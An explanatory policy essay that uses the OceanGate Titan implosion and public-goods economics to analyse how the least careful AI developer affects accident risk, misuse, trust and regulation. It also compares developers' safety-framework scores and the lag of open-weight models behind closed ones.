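# How the Least Careful AI Developer Affects Risk, Trust and Regulation for the Whole Industry

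## What it means for one careless developer to set the terms for all

Several companies build powerful AI models, and they differ in how carefully they test those models, secure them and limit what people can do with them. People who work on AI policy often worry that the least careful company determines how much danger the public faces, whether anyone trusts AI companies, and what the law demands of them all. Other industries have had the same worry. In 2018, members of the small industry that builds and runs crewed submersibles expressed it in a letter to another member, the American company OceanGate.

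OceanGate was developing the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull, to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, some 3,800 metres down. In March 2018 Will Kohnen, who chaired the Marine Technology Society's committee on submersibles, addressed a letter to OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, on behalf of the society's members in the trade. He warned that Rush's "experimental" approach could have "serious consequences for everyone in the industry" (Marine Technology Society, 2018). The members feared that a single accident could undo the reputation they had earned over 40 years of safe diving. They asked OceanGate to let a classification society, a firm that inspects vessels against published engineering standards, review and witness its prototype tests. They also complained that OceanGate advertised the Titan as meeting or exceeding one such firm's standards while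 apparently not intending to follow that firm's rules.

Kohnen later told Reuters, in an interview carried by Marine Technology News, that he and Rush had talked it over and "agreed to disagree". The Marine Technology Society could do little more. According to its *Message from MTS Leadership*, it does not make rules or regulate anyone.

On June 18, 2023 the Titan imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. The chairman of the two-year American inquiry called the loss preventable. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) attributes it mainly to OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. A monitoring system had recorded signs of trouble in the hull during the 2022 expedition, but the company did nothing about them before the next season. The U.S. Coast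 Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) explains that managers let money shortages and customers' expectations outweigh the authority of the person in charge of each dive. It also describes how OceanGate kept regulators away by intimidating people, using allowances meant for scientific work and relying on its good reputation. A whistleblower had complained to the federal workplace-safety agency in 2018, but the agency failed to investigate in time. Canadian investigators, who finished in June 2026, found that the hull had probably weakened with each dive and criticised their own country's maritime regulator, according to The Maritime Executive's *Canada Calls for Regulatory Oversight in Final Report on Titan Implosion*.

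The submersible industry was right to fear an accident, but it is less clear whether it was right about the consequences for everyone else. The market for tourist dives to the Titanic seemed to close at once, but KTVZ's *A year after the Titan tragedy* describes an industry that otherwise held up, with operators stressing their own safety and portraying OceanGate as a rogue. Patrick Lahey, who runs the builder Triton Submarines, concedes in SuperyachtNews' *Triton, trailblazer of the dark oceans* that the loss cast a "dark shadow", but thinks the public has learned to tell certified vessels from the Titan. He was still defending the rest of the industry two years later in *Safe Sub Journeys Remain Norm, Despite Titan Implosion* (Lardy, 2025). A Dutch builder, U-Boat Worx, told the Star Tribune soon after the accident that it had seen no cancellations, though it was too early to know the longer-term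 effects. In contrast, nss magazine's *Billionaires don't want to give up undersea tourism* reports that demand fell and companies cut staff, with a gradual recovery after about a year. The positive accounts come from people who sell submersibles and the negative one from a lifestyle magazine, so a count of orders would be better evidence than any of them. Demand most likely dipped, most sharply for trips to the Titanic, but did not collapse.

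Several of the American board's 17 recommendations would impose rules on companies that had done nothing wrong. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, they include federal requirements for every submersible on scientific or commercial dives, official documentation for all American submersibles, and a requirement that operators submit dive and emergency plans to the local Coast Guard officer. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board asked for an expert study of submersibles and new regulations based on it, Good Morning America reported. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Titan submersible operated without oversight* (2026) announced six more recommendations. One would extend risk-based oversight to Canadian commercial vessels of any type that need no certificate (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 2026). OceanGate was only one reason for that proposal, since the board had been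 investigating accidents with uncertified tugs and fishing boats for years. Recommendations are not law, and when the American report came out in August 2025, the head of the Coast Guard had not yet decided which of them to accept.

### Danger, trust and rules

The fear of "serious consequences for everyone" covers three different claims, any of which can be true even if the others are false. The least careful company may determine how much danger everyone faces, how far the public trusts all the companies, or which rules all of them must follow.

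Kohnen counted roughly ten submersibles in the world that could dive as deep as the Titanic, and only the Titan lacked certification, Marine Technology News reported. The Titan's weak hull did not make diving in the others more dangerous. It did affect some outsiders, because the crews of 11 vessels and four aircraft had to search more than 12,000 square nautical miles of ocean, by the U.S. Coast Guard's count. Economists call an effect on people who had no part in the decision behind it an externality. The Titan harmed outsiders much less than it harmed the people aboard, but with AI the harm to outsiders could easily be the larger part. For example, a thief could use an AI model to plan a computer break-in and steal the savings of someone who has never used the model or heard of its maker.

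The claim about danger is therefore more plausible for AI than it was for submersibles. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the claim fits only the AI risks that depend on whichever company has the weakest protections, because other harms add up across companies.

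Trust works differently. It is a little like what economists call a public good, which is something that its provider cannot keep anyone from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published method for testing AI models is a public good, because any company can copy it, including one that didn't help fund it. The submersible industry's 40-year safety record was similar. Every company that built submersibles got some benefit from it, including OceanGate, which had refused the inspections that helped produce it. But the record was fragile, because one company could ruin that benefit for the rest.

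A certificate from a classification society is closer to a club good, a benefit that members share and can deny to others. If customers look for the certificate, an accident in an uncertified vessel may not hurt certified builders much, and Lahey says customers did learn to look for it. The weakness is that a company can claim the same standing as certified builders without being certified, as OceanGate did in its advertising.

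AI companies could lose trust over something that poses no great danger. A chatbot that insults its users does little lasting damage, but it may still put buyers off chatbots in general. Real danger can also leave every company's reputation intact, for example if a criminal uses a careless company's model and nobody ever traces the crime to it.

Legislators can respond to one company's failure by imposing duties on all companies, even when customers can easily tell them apart. The investigators proposed roughly this for submersibles. The new law may also fail to reach the company that worried legislators, because a careless developer abroad may go on adding to the danger while the law binds only its more careful rivals at home.

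How a careful company should respond depends on which of these problems it has. If it is losing people's trust, it can pay for an outside inspection and show them the result. An inspection won't stop a rival's model from helping thieves break into computers, which requires changing what the rival does or making the computers more secure. If the company's main risk is new rules, it should care a good deal about where legislators draw the line between the developers they cover and the ones they leave out.

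### Who makes powerful AI, and how far apart the makers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, and all are based in the United States or owned by a US company. They keep their best models closed, meaning customers can use them only through an app or interface that the developer controls. This lets the developer refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off abusers. These measures are safeguards, as is anything else that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe, such as testing before release and security against theft.

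The developer of an open-weight model gives up some control over it. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. People can adapt such a model to their own needs and work on it together, but they can also remove its guardrails, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

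Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, though Amazon released a large one on December 1, 2026. Some companies release both open and closed models. Alibaba has done so, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists both types from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking from September 1, 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

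The ranking of AI models changes quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index in October, before Moonshot had released the model's weights.

The lag of open-weight developers behind closed ones is usually measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which a closed model had first reached 177 days before.

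Others have measured skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, usually called "cyber". Britain's AI Security Institute did so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI gives its own estimate in *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared a DeepSeek model with leading models on a broad set of tests.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Open-weight model | Months behind |
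|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | About 3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Ergo (Amazon) | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |

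These figures differ partly because the testers chose different models and tests. They also show no steady trend. AISI found the cyber gap narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four the following May. The gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and it fell another day behind with each day that passed. All the estimates use publicly available closed models. As Raschka points out, companies may have had stronger ones in private for some time, in which case the leaders are further ahead than the table suggests.

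As a rough working estimate for regulators, a leading developer's safeguards can keep an ability out of general circulation for three to eight months. After that, a downloadable model will probably have the same ability, and its safety will depend on a different company.

### Least careful, lagging and smallest

The least careful developer is the one that takes the weakest precautions relative to the danger of its systems. A lagging developer, one that trails the leaders in capability or market position, is not necessarily the least careful. A company is not careless for taking hardly any precautions if its model can do nothing worse than mislabel photographs. A leader may take more precautions than anyone else and still be the least careful, if its model is dangerous enough.

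Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese open-weight developers in a similar position behind the industry's leaders, but that position did not force them to be equally careful. Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working software exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that Z.ai had released its model without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Both accounts come from interested parties. Moonshot was describing its own conduct before outsiders could download the model and check, and Fasano and Fleischer's post is the work of Anthropic, a competitor.

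Size is also a poor guide. Moonshot is a start-up, yet its best open-weight model is about three months ahead of the one from Amazon, one of the world's largest companies. OceanGate was small enough that Rush was involved in everything from hiring to hull design, but it was not far behind other companies. By the end of 2022 the Titan had made 17 dives at the Titanic, in a hull of unusual design that more cautious builders had warned against. A regulator looking for the company furthest behind would have missed OceanGate.

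### The judgements to make

A regulator, an industry body or a more careful developer who wants to act on any of this has a series of judgements to make, roughly in this order:

1. Which AI risks depend on the least careful developer, and which depend on all developers together or on the best of them.
2. Which developer is in fact the least careful, going by evidence that outsiders can check.
3. How far competition and shortage of money explain its lack of care.
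4. How much one company's failure costs its rivals, judging by other industries.
5. Whether failures at single AI companies have so far hurt the others in the same way.
6. What a careful developer should do when a rival has weaker safeguards.
7. Whether an industry body could raise the lowest standard, given that the submersible trade's society could only write a letter.
8. Whether the law should cover every developer or only the most advanced.
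9. Which of these conclusions have enough evidence behind them to act on now.

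## Working out which risks depend on the least careful developer

Economists had normally assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute to a public good. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) described two other possibilities. In a weakest-link case, everyone gets only the smallest contribution. His example is Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each resident can build a dike along their own piece of coast. If the sea rises over the lowest dike, it floods everyone, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest of their neighbours' dikes. In a best-shot case, everyone gets the largest contribution, because the community needs only one success, from anyone.

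Each of the three rules applies to some real problems. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduces a table by the economist Scott Barrett that sorts global public goods by these rules. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, and a single capable country could deflect an asteroid for all the others.

Few cases are as extreme as Anarchia. Often the lowest contributor matters most but the others' efforts still help, which economists call a "weaker-link" case. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, treats keeping out foreign pests this way. A region that does more than its neighbour still gets some benefit from the extra effort, but less and less as the difference grows.

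In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people and X is what the community gets. The last three columns give X for two people when they contribute 1 and 4 units, when the lower contributor adds one more unit, and when the higher contributor adds it instead.

| Case | Formula | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
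| Weaker link | X = (β₁x₁^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The weaker-link formula comes from *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007). Each β sets how much one person's contribution counts, and ρ controls how far the low contributions dominate. If ρ and all the weights are 1, the formula gives the ordinary sum. As ρ falls below 1, low contributions count for more, and in the limit only the lowest matters. As ρ rises above 1, the same happens with high contributions. The table uses weights of one half and a ρ of −1. With those values, an extra unit from the lower contributor is worth 16 times as much as one from the higher contributor.

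Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a simpler version without exponents. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, with the largest weight on the smallest contribution. The result is the sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.

Hirshleifer concluded that people would neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. A resident of Anarchia who builds no dike isn't protected by the neighbours' dikes, whereas every country can wait for another to deal with the asteroid. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in experiments (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

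That good news for islanders probably doesn't carry over to AI. An islander with a low dike gets flooded along with everyone else, whereas a developer with weak safeguards may lose very little because much of the harm falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make nonconsensual intimate images of another person.

New entrants can also make a weakest-link problem worse. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, applies the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. If effort is harder for some people than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because any newcomer may be worse than the worst so far. A system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable as people join. So a growing number of developers increases a weakest-link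 AI risk even if the typical newcomer is as careful as the existing companies.

The type of risk also affects which legal remedy works. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure pays for it, however careful they were. Varian shows that this can backfire in a weakest-link system, which needs everyone's effort, because people who expect full compensation have no reason to make any. He finds that a standard of due care works better, under which only those who fall below the standard pay for a failure. Barrett's table likewise lists universal minimum standards as the aim of cooperation on weakest-link goods.

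### Accidents that could harm everyone

Suppose that five companies each run some risk of a catastrophic accident in a given year, such as losing control of a powerful AI system. One accident at any of them is enough to harm everybody. If p₁ to pₙ are the companies' individual risks, and the accidents are independent of each other, then:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one company gets through the year without an accident. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that every company does, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one has an accident. Engineers use the same calculation for a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this the series model in its handbook on reliability.

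Say that four of the companies are careful and have a risk of 0.1% each, while the fifth has a risk of 5%. The chance of a year without an accident is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95, or 94.62%, so the total risk is 5.38%. If the four careful companies removed all of their own risk, the total would fall only to 5.0%. If the careless company halved its risk, the total would fall to 2.89%. If it became as careful as the others, the total would be 0.5%.

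A company can therefore do everything right and still leave the public almost as exposed as before. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still release dangerous ones.

But when the individual risks are small, the total is very close to their sum, so this is not a true weakest-link risk. On Anarchia, raising one of the higher dikes achieves nothing. Here, cutting a careful company's risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers the total by 0.095 points, almost as much as the 0.100 points from the same cut at the careless company. The careless company matters most because it has fifty times as much risk to remove as any of the others, and often because its first improvements are cheap.

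The conclusion changes if the companies are more alike. Five companies with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 4.9%, and halving the risk at any one of them only lowers this to 4.4%. Many careful companies can also pose as much risk together as one careless company. Fifty companies at 0.1% each have a combined risk of 4.9%, so if the worst company had a similar risk on its own, a regulator who watched only that company would miss about half of the danger.

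These percentages are invented, and real ones for individual companies would be hard to find. Expert surveys usually cover AI as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% on average if organisations and governments took no further measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

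A figure like that can't show whether one company is the problem. If all of the 21.5% came from independent accidents, it would fit five companies with a risk of about 4.7% each, or four with no risk and one with a risk of 21.5%. A regulator should work on all five in the first case and focus on the one risky company in the second. The experts' category also includes deliberate misuse, which follows a different rule.

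### Misuse, where the attacker picks the model

A criminal who wants help from an AI model can choose which one to use. The sensible choice is the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the job. A model that refuses nothing still won't help someone hack into a bank if it can't write working code.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare unsafe AI development with infectious disease: it can start in any one place and then threaten everyone. For misuse, this needs the added condition that the model is capable enough. Let c be how capable a company's model is at the task, s the strength of its safeguards, and T the capability that the task requires. Then:

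Protection = the lowest s among all models whose c is at least T

Take three imaginary companies, with both qualities scored on arbitrary scales:

| Company | Capability (c) | Safeguards (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 |
| B | 70 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 1 |

An attack that requires a capability of 80 is possible only with A's model, so the public's protection is 8. For an attack that requires 60, the attacker would use B's model, and the protection is 5. C is by far the least strict of the three developers, but it matters only for attacks that require 40 or less.

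Now suppose that C trains a better model, with a capability of 75, without changing its safeguards. Protection against the attack that requires 60 falls from 5 to 1, although A and B have changed nothing. Protection against the attack that requires 80 stays at 8. So a regulator who wants early warning should watch how quickly careless companies' models improve as well as how careless the companies are.

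When only one leading company's model can do something, protection against the risk depends on that company's safeguards. Open-weight models usually catch up in roughly three to eight months. If several leading companies reach the ability at about the same time, protection during those months depends on the company with the weakest safeguards.

A model can be excellent at finding flaws in software and poor at biology, so each kind of attack needs its own list of models that are good enough. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but its developer can still be careful by lowering c for a dangerous task instead of raising s. Moonshot said it had done this for software exploits with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

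The formula also assumes that attackers compare models, and many probably don't. Someone with a passing idea for a fraud may try the chatbot they already pay for and give up if it refuses. Others lack the hardware or skill to run a large open-weight model. Stronger safeguards at A and B will stop some of these people even while C's model is available, which makes this kind of misuse a weaker-link risk. The strict weakest-link formula is a better guess for a professional criminal group or a spy agency, which has the time to compare models. The formula also doesn't justify A and B dropping their safeguards once C has caught up, because matching a weak rival avoids adding risk only under narrow conditions.

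### Everyday harms, where reach matters

Most AI failures are neither catastrophes nor crimes. A chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, or invents a legal case that a lawyer then cites in court. Nobody went looking for the worst model, and one company's mistake doesn't flood the whole island. The harms just add up, in proportion to how many people use each model and how often it goes wrong:

Total harm = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

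Here u is a company's number of users and h is the number of harms per user. A careful company with 500 million users and 1 harm per million users causes 500 harms. A careless company with 10 million users and 20 harms per million causes 200. The careless company is twenty times as dangerous to each of its users, but the careful one causes more than twice as many harms in total. Halving the careful company's rate would prevent 250 harms, more than shutting down the careless company would.

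That doesn't make the careless company acceptable, because its users face a much higher risk and may not know it. Its problems may also be much cheaper to fix, since a company with 20 harms per million has probably skipped some precautions that others take routinely. But a regulator who wants to reduce total harm should not assume that it's best to start with the worst company.

Users can also move between the two companies. Suppose the large company halves its rate by refusing more requests, and some annoyed users switch to the small one. If about 13 million switched, only 2.6% of the large company's users, the extra harm would cancel out the whole improvement. So a careless company with few users can still limit what a careful one achieves, if it is the obvious alternative for dissatisfied customers.

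The reach of a company's model is easy to underestimate because many people use it through another company's product. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework* paper mentions Australian civil servants, who increasingly use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. Those civil servants are exposed to any fault in the models they use, even if they have never opened an OpenAI account.

A harm's seriousness does not determine which formula applies. Fake intimate images may be as common as bad medical advice, but they follow the misuse formula because the people who want to make them choose their tool, and will tend to choose one that doesn't refuse. Many image models are capable enough to make these images, so T is low and the company with the weakest safeguards on the list can be very small.

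### Research and defences that everyone can use

Safety research is mostly a best-shot good, because any company can copy a published method. Blomquist and colleagues give the examples of formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended) and methods for making AI systems robust. AI Impacts puts the technical problems of controlling very advanced AI in the same category. A developer that does no safety research doesn't diminish what the others find.

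Best-shot goods are hard to fund. In Varian's model, only the participant with the most to gain relative to its cost makes an effort, and the rest rely on it. That participant weighs only its own benefit, so it does less than would be best for everyone. This is an argument for public funding, whether or not the industry includes a careless company.

Discovering a safety method is a best-shot good, but the benefit of using it depends on which companies adopt it. In the earlier example, five companies had a total accident risk of 5.38%. A published technique that halves the risk at any company that adopts it would lower the total to 5.19% if only the four careful companies used it, and to 2.69% if the careless one did too. Nearly all of the benefit depends on the company least likely to adopt it. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper or easier to install may therefore be worth more than research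 that makes it slightly more effective.

Publishing safety research can also do harm. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some of it makes AI more capable. For example, a better understanding of a model's inner workings could help people supervise it, but also help them build riskier applications. If a careless company took the extra capability and ignored the safety advice, its model might become good enough for attacks that were previously beyond it.

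Defensive tools don't need the careless company's cooperation. If a company uses its AI to find a flaw in widely used software, and the software's maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safer from attackers, whichever model those attackers use. Economists eventually raised a similar objection about Anarchia. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, pointed out that a resident can build a dike around all of their own land, including the border with the lazy neighbour, so that their protection no longer depends on the lowest dike on the coast.

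Brooks also worked out how much extra building this requires. On a square island divided equally between two people, each has a coast equal to two sides of the square. A resident who also walls off the inland border has to build three sides. The neighbour can use the inland dike for free and build only two, so together they build five sides instead of the four they would need if they cooperated. Similarly, banks can strengthen their computer systems without waiting for every AI company to be careful, but they pay for work that would be unnecessary if every company were. Some harms leave little room for this kind of private defence. For example, it is far harder to protect a person from a new virus than to protect a computer from an attack.

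### When several companies fail for the same reason

The formula for accidents works only if the companies' failures are independent, which NIST lists as one of the conditions for the series model. That condition is doubtful for AI because developers learn from the same published research, hire each other's staff and train their models in similar ways. A flaw in a shared method could affect all of them at once.

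PTC's *Product Rule*, a guide from an engineering software company, explains how shared causes of failure make the formula inaccurate. If a violent shock hits two identical parts and is strong enough to break one, it will probably break the other. A machine that needs both parts is therefore more reliable than the formula predicts, because the failures tend to happen together. If the second part is only a spare, the machine is less reliable than the formula predicts, because the spare tends to break at the same time.

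However closely the companies' failures are linked, the total risk can't be lower than the largest individual risk or higher than the sum of all of them. For the four careful companies and the careless one, that means between 5.0% and 5.4%, so assuming independence hardly changes the result. For five companies at 1% each, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Shared causes make the calculation unreliable mainly when the companies have similar risks, and in that case no single company is the weakest link.

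A low total chance of an accident can be misleading, though. If the five similar companies always failed together, the chance of any accident would fall from 4.9% to 1%, but the chance that all five failed in the same year would rise from one in ten billion to one in a hundred. This would be very bad for anyone counting on one company's AI to contain the damage from another's, or for a hospital that used a second model to check the first. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) suggests that researchers have paid little attention to such problems. Its review of work connecting the fields of AI safety and AI ethics found only six papers on whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together.

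The danger with misuse is that a single trick may get past many companies' safeguards. If attackers can develop it on a careless company's model and then use it on the others, the careful companies' values of s fall too, and the scores in the table overstate how well those companies protect people. A shared flaw matters less for everyday harms. It makes some years worse than others, but the average total is still the sum of users times harm rates.

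These formulas also treat each company's conduct as fixed. If a careless rival leads the others to take fewer precautions, it adds more to the danger than its own p.

### A test for any risk

The following questions are enough to sort most AI risks:

1. **Does someone choose a model in order to do harm?** If so, list the models that are capable enough for the task. The one with the weakest safeguards determines the protection, and a careless company that is not on the list can wait.
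2. **If nobody chooses, could one accident harm everyone?** Estimate each company's risk and compare the largest with the sum of the rest. Start with the worst company if its risk is the larger of the two, and otherwise work on all of them.
3. **Does the harm consist of many separate cases?** Multiply each company's rate of harm by its reach, including people who use its model through other products. Start wherever an affordable improvement would prevent the most harm.
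4. **Could the same flaw affect several companies?** If so, replace the total accident risk with a range from the largest individual risk to the sum, and consider separately what would happen if they all failed together.

A proposed remedy should instead be judged by whether it still works if the least careful company ignores it. A software update still works for everyone who installs it, but a new method of training safer models does not pass this test, because its value depends on which companies adopt it.

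The theft of a model's weights shows how the test works. A foreign spy agency chooses its target, so the first question applies. It wants a model close to the best in the world, which rules out most companies, however poor their security. It also has no reason to steal weights that anyone can download. That leaves a handful of frontier developers with closed models. For this risk, the least careful developer that matters is the one among them with the weakest security, and it may well have a good reputation for safety.

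## Identifying the least careful developer

Outsiders see little of the care an AI company takes. They can read its published safety policy, test its models, look for signs of how well it secures its computers, and collect reports of what has gone wrong. A regulator relying on only one of these sources could easily mistake a secretive or small company for a careless one and overlook a more dangerous company.

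### What companies promise

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. These policies describe which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models, what it will do if it finds them, and who decides whether a model goes ahead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, compared the 12 frameworks that companies had published in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

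They marked each framework against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it ignores the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and 100% if the authors could ask for nothing more. A firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "may consider". The criteria have different weights, but they fall into four groups that count equally:

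- Risk identification is about how a company looks for risks, including new ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk it will accept, and which measurable warning signs would make it act.
- Risk treatment is about the precautions themselves, such as security and limits on use, and about checking that they work.
- Risk governance is about who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

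Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

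Cohere's score is weak evidence that the company is careless. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, notes that Cohere's framework emphasises risks in particular fields rather than catastrophes. Cohere also left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on those dangers is still immature. A company with such a framework will score poorly on criteria designed around catastrophes, however well it protects its customers.

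Cohere also ranked last only among companies that had published something. Six others, including France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, had made the same promise in Seoul and not kept it, according to Stelling and colleagues. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made the promise at all. None of these eight received a score, so Cohere would have avoided last place by publishing nothing.

A company can also publish a framework and not follow it. The American company xAI had committed to sharing its safety test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the report in which developers normally publish them. A draft of xAI's framework had set limits for hacking ability that Grok 4 turned out to exceed, and the final version, published in August 2025, omitted them. The final framework still scored 16%, twice as much as Cohere's. Conversely, a company with good safety practices but a short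 policy document would score badly.

Smaller companies may find it easier to make promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that the authors considered most advanced. They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that a company with less capable models faces less pressure to keep its promises. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which makes promises more believable but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

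### What expert reviewers conclude

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considers conduct as well as promises. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that it sent to the companies, and sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas:

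- Risk assessment
- Current harms
- Safety frameworks
- Existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance and accountability
- Information sharing

Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six results, using the American scale, on which an A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety.

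The two assessments together cover 16 companies:

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Index grade and score, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | Not covered |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not covered |
| Amazon | 18% | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |
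| NVIDIA | 16% | Not covered |
| Magic | 11% | Not covered |
| Naver | 10% | Not covered |
| Cohere | 8% | Not covered |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | No framework | D− (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No framework | F (0.33) |

Only five companies appear in both assessments. Both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest and xAI lowest, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only written commitments, and Meta's are more explicit. Other assessments also give credit for safety research and model cards, which helps Google DeepMind. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks.

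Cohere came last in one of the two assessments and Mistral in the other, but each company appears in only one. Neither assessment covers Moonshot, although its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the open-weight model closest to the leaders in December 2026. A regulator who wants to find the least careful developer should therefore start with a list of every company that makes capable models rather than a published ranking.

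The lower places in the Index also change quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, xAI was fourth and Alibaba was last of eight, but only 0.19 points separated them. By the summer, xAI had fallen to seventh and Alibaba had risen to sixth, even though Alibaba's score had dropped from 0.98 to 0.87. Mistral, which the earlier edition hadn't covered, was last.

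Some of these low grades probably reflect a lack of disclosure. The four companies that did not return the institute's survey (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI) finished in the bottom four places. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, and the institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, though careless companies may also be more likely to ignore surveys. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which reflects its political position more than the safety of its current models.

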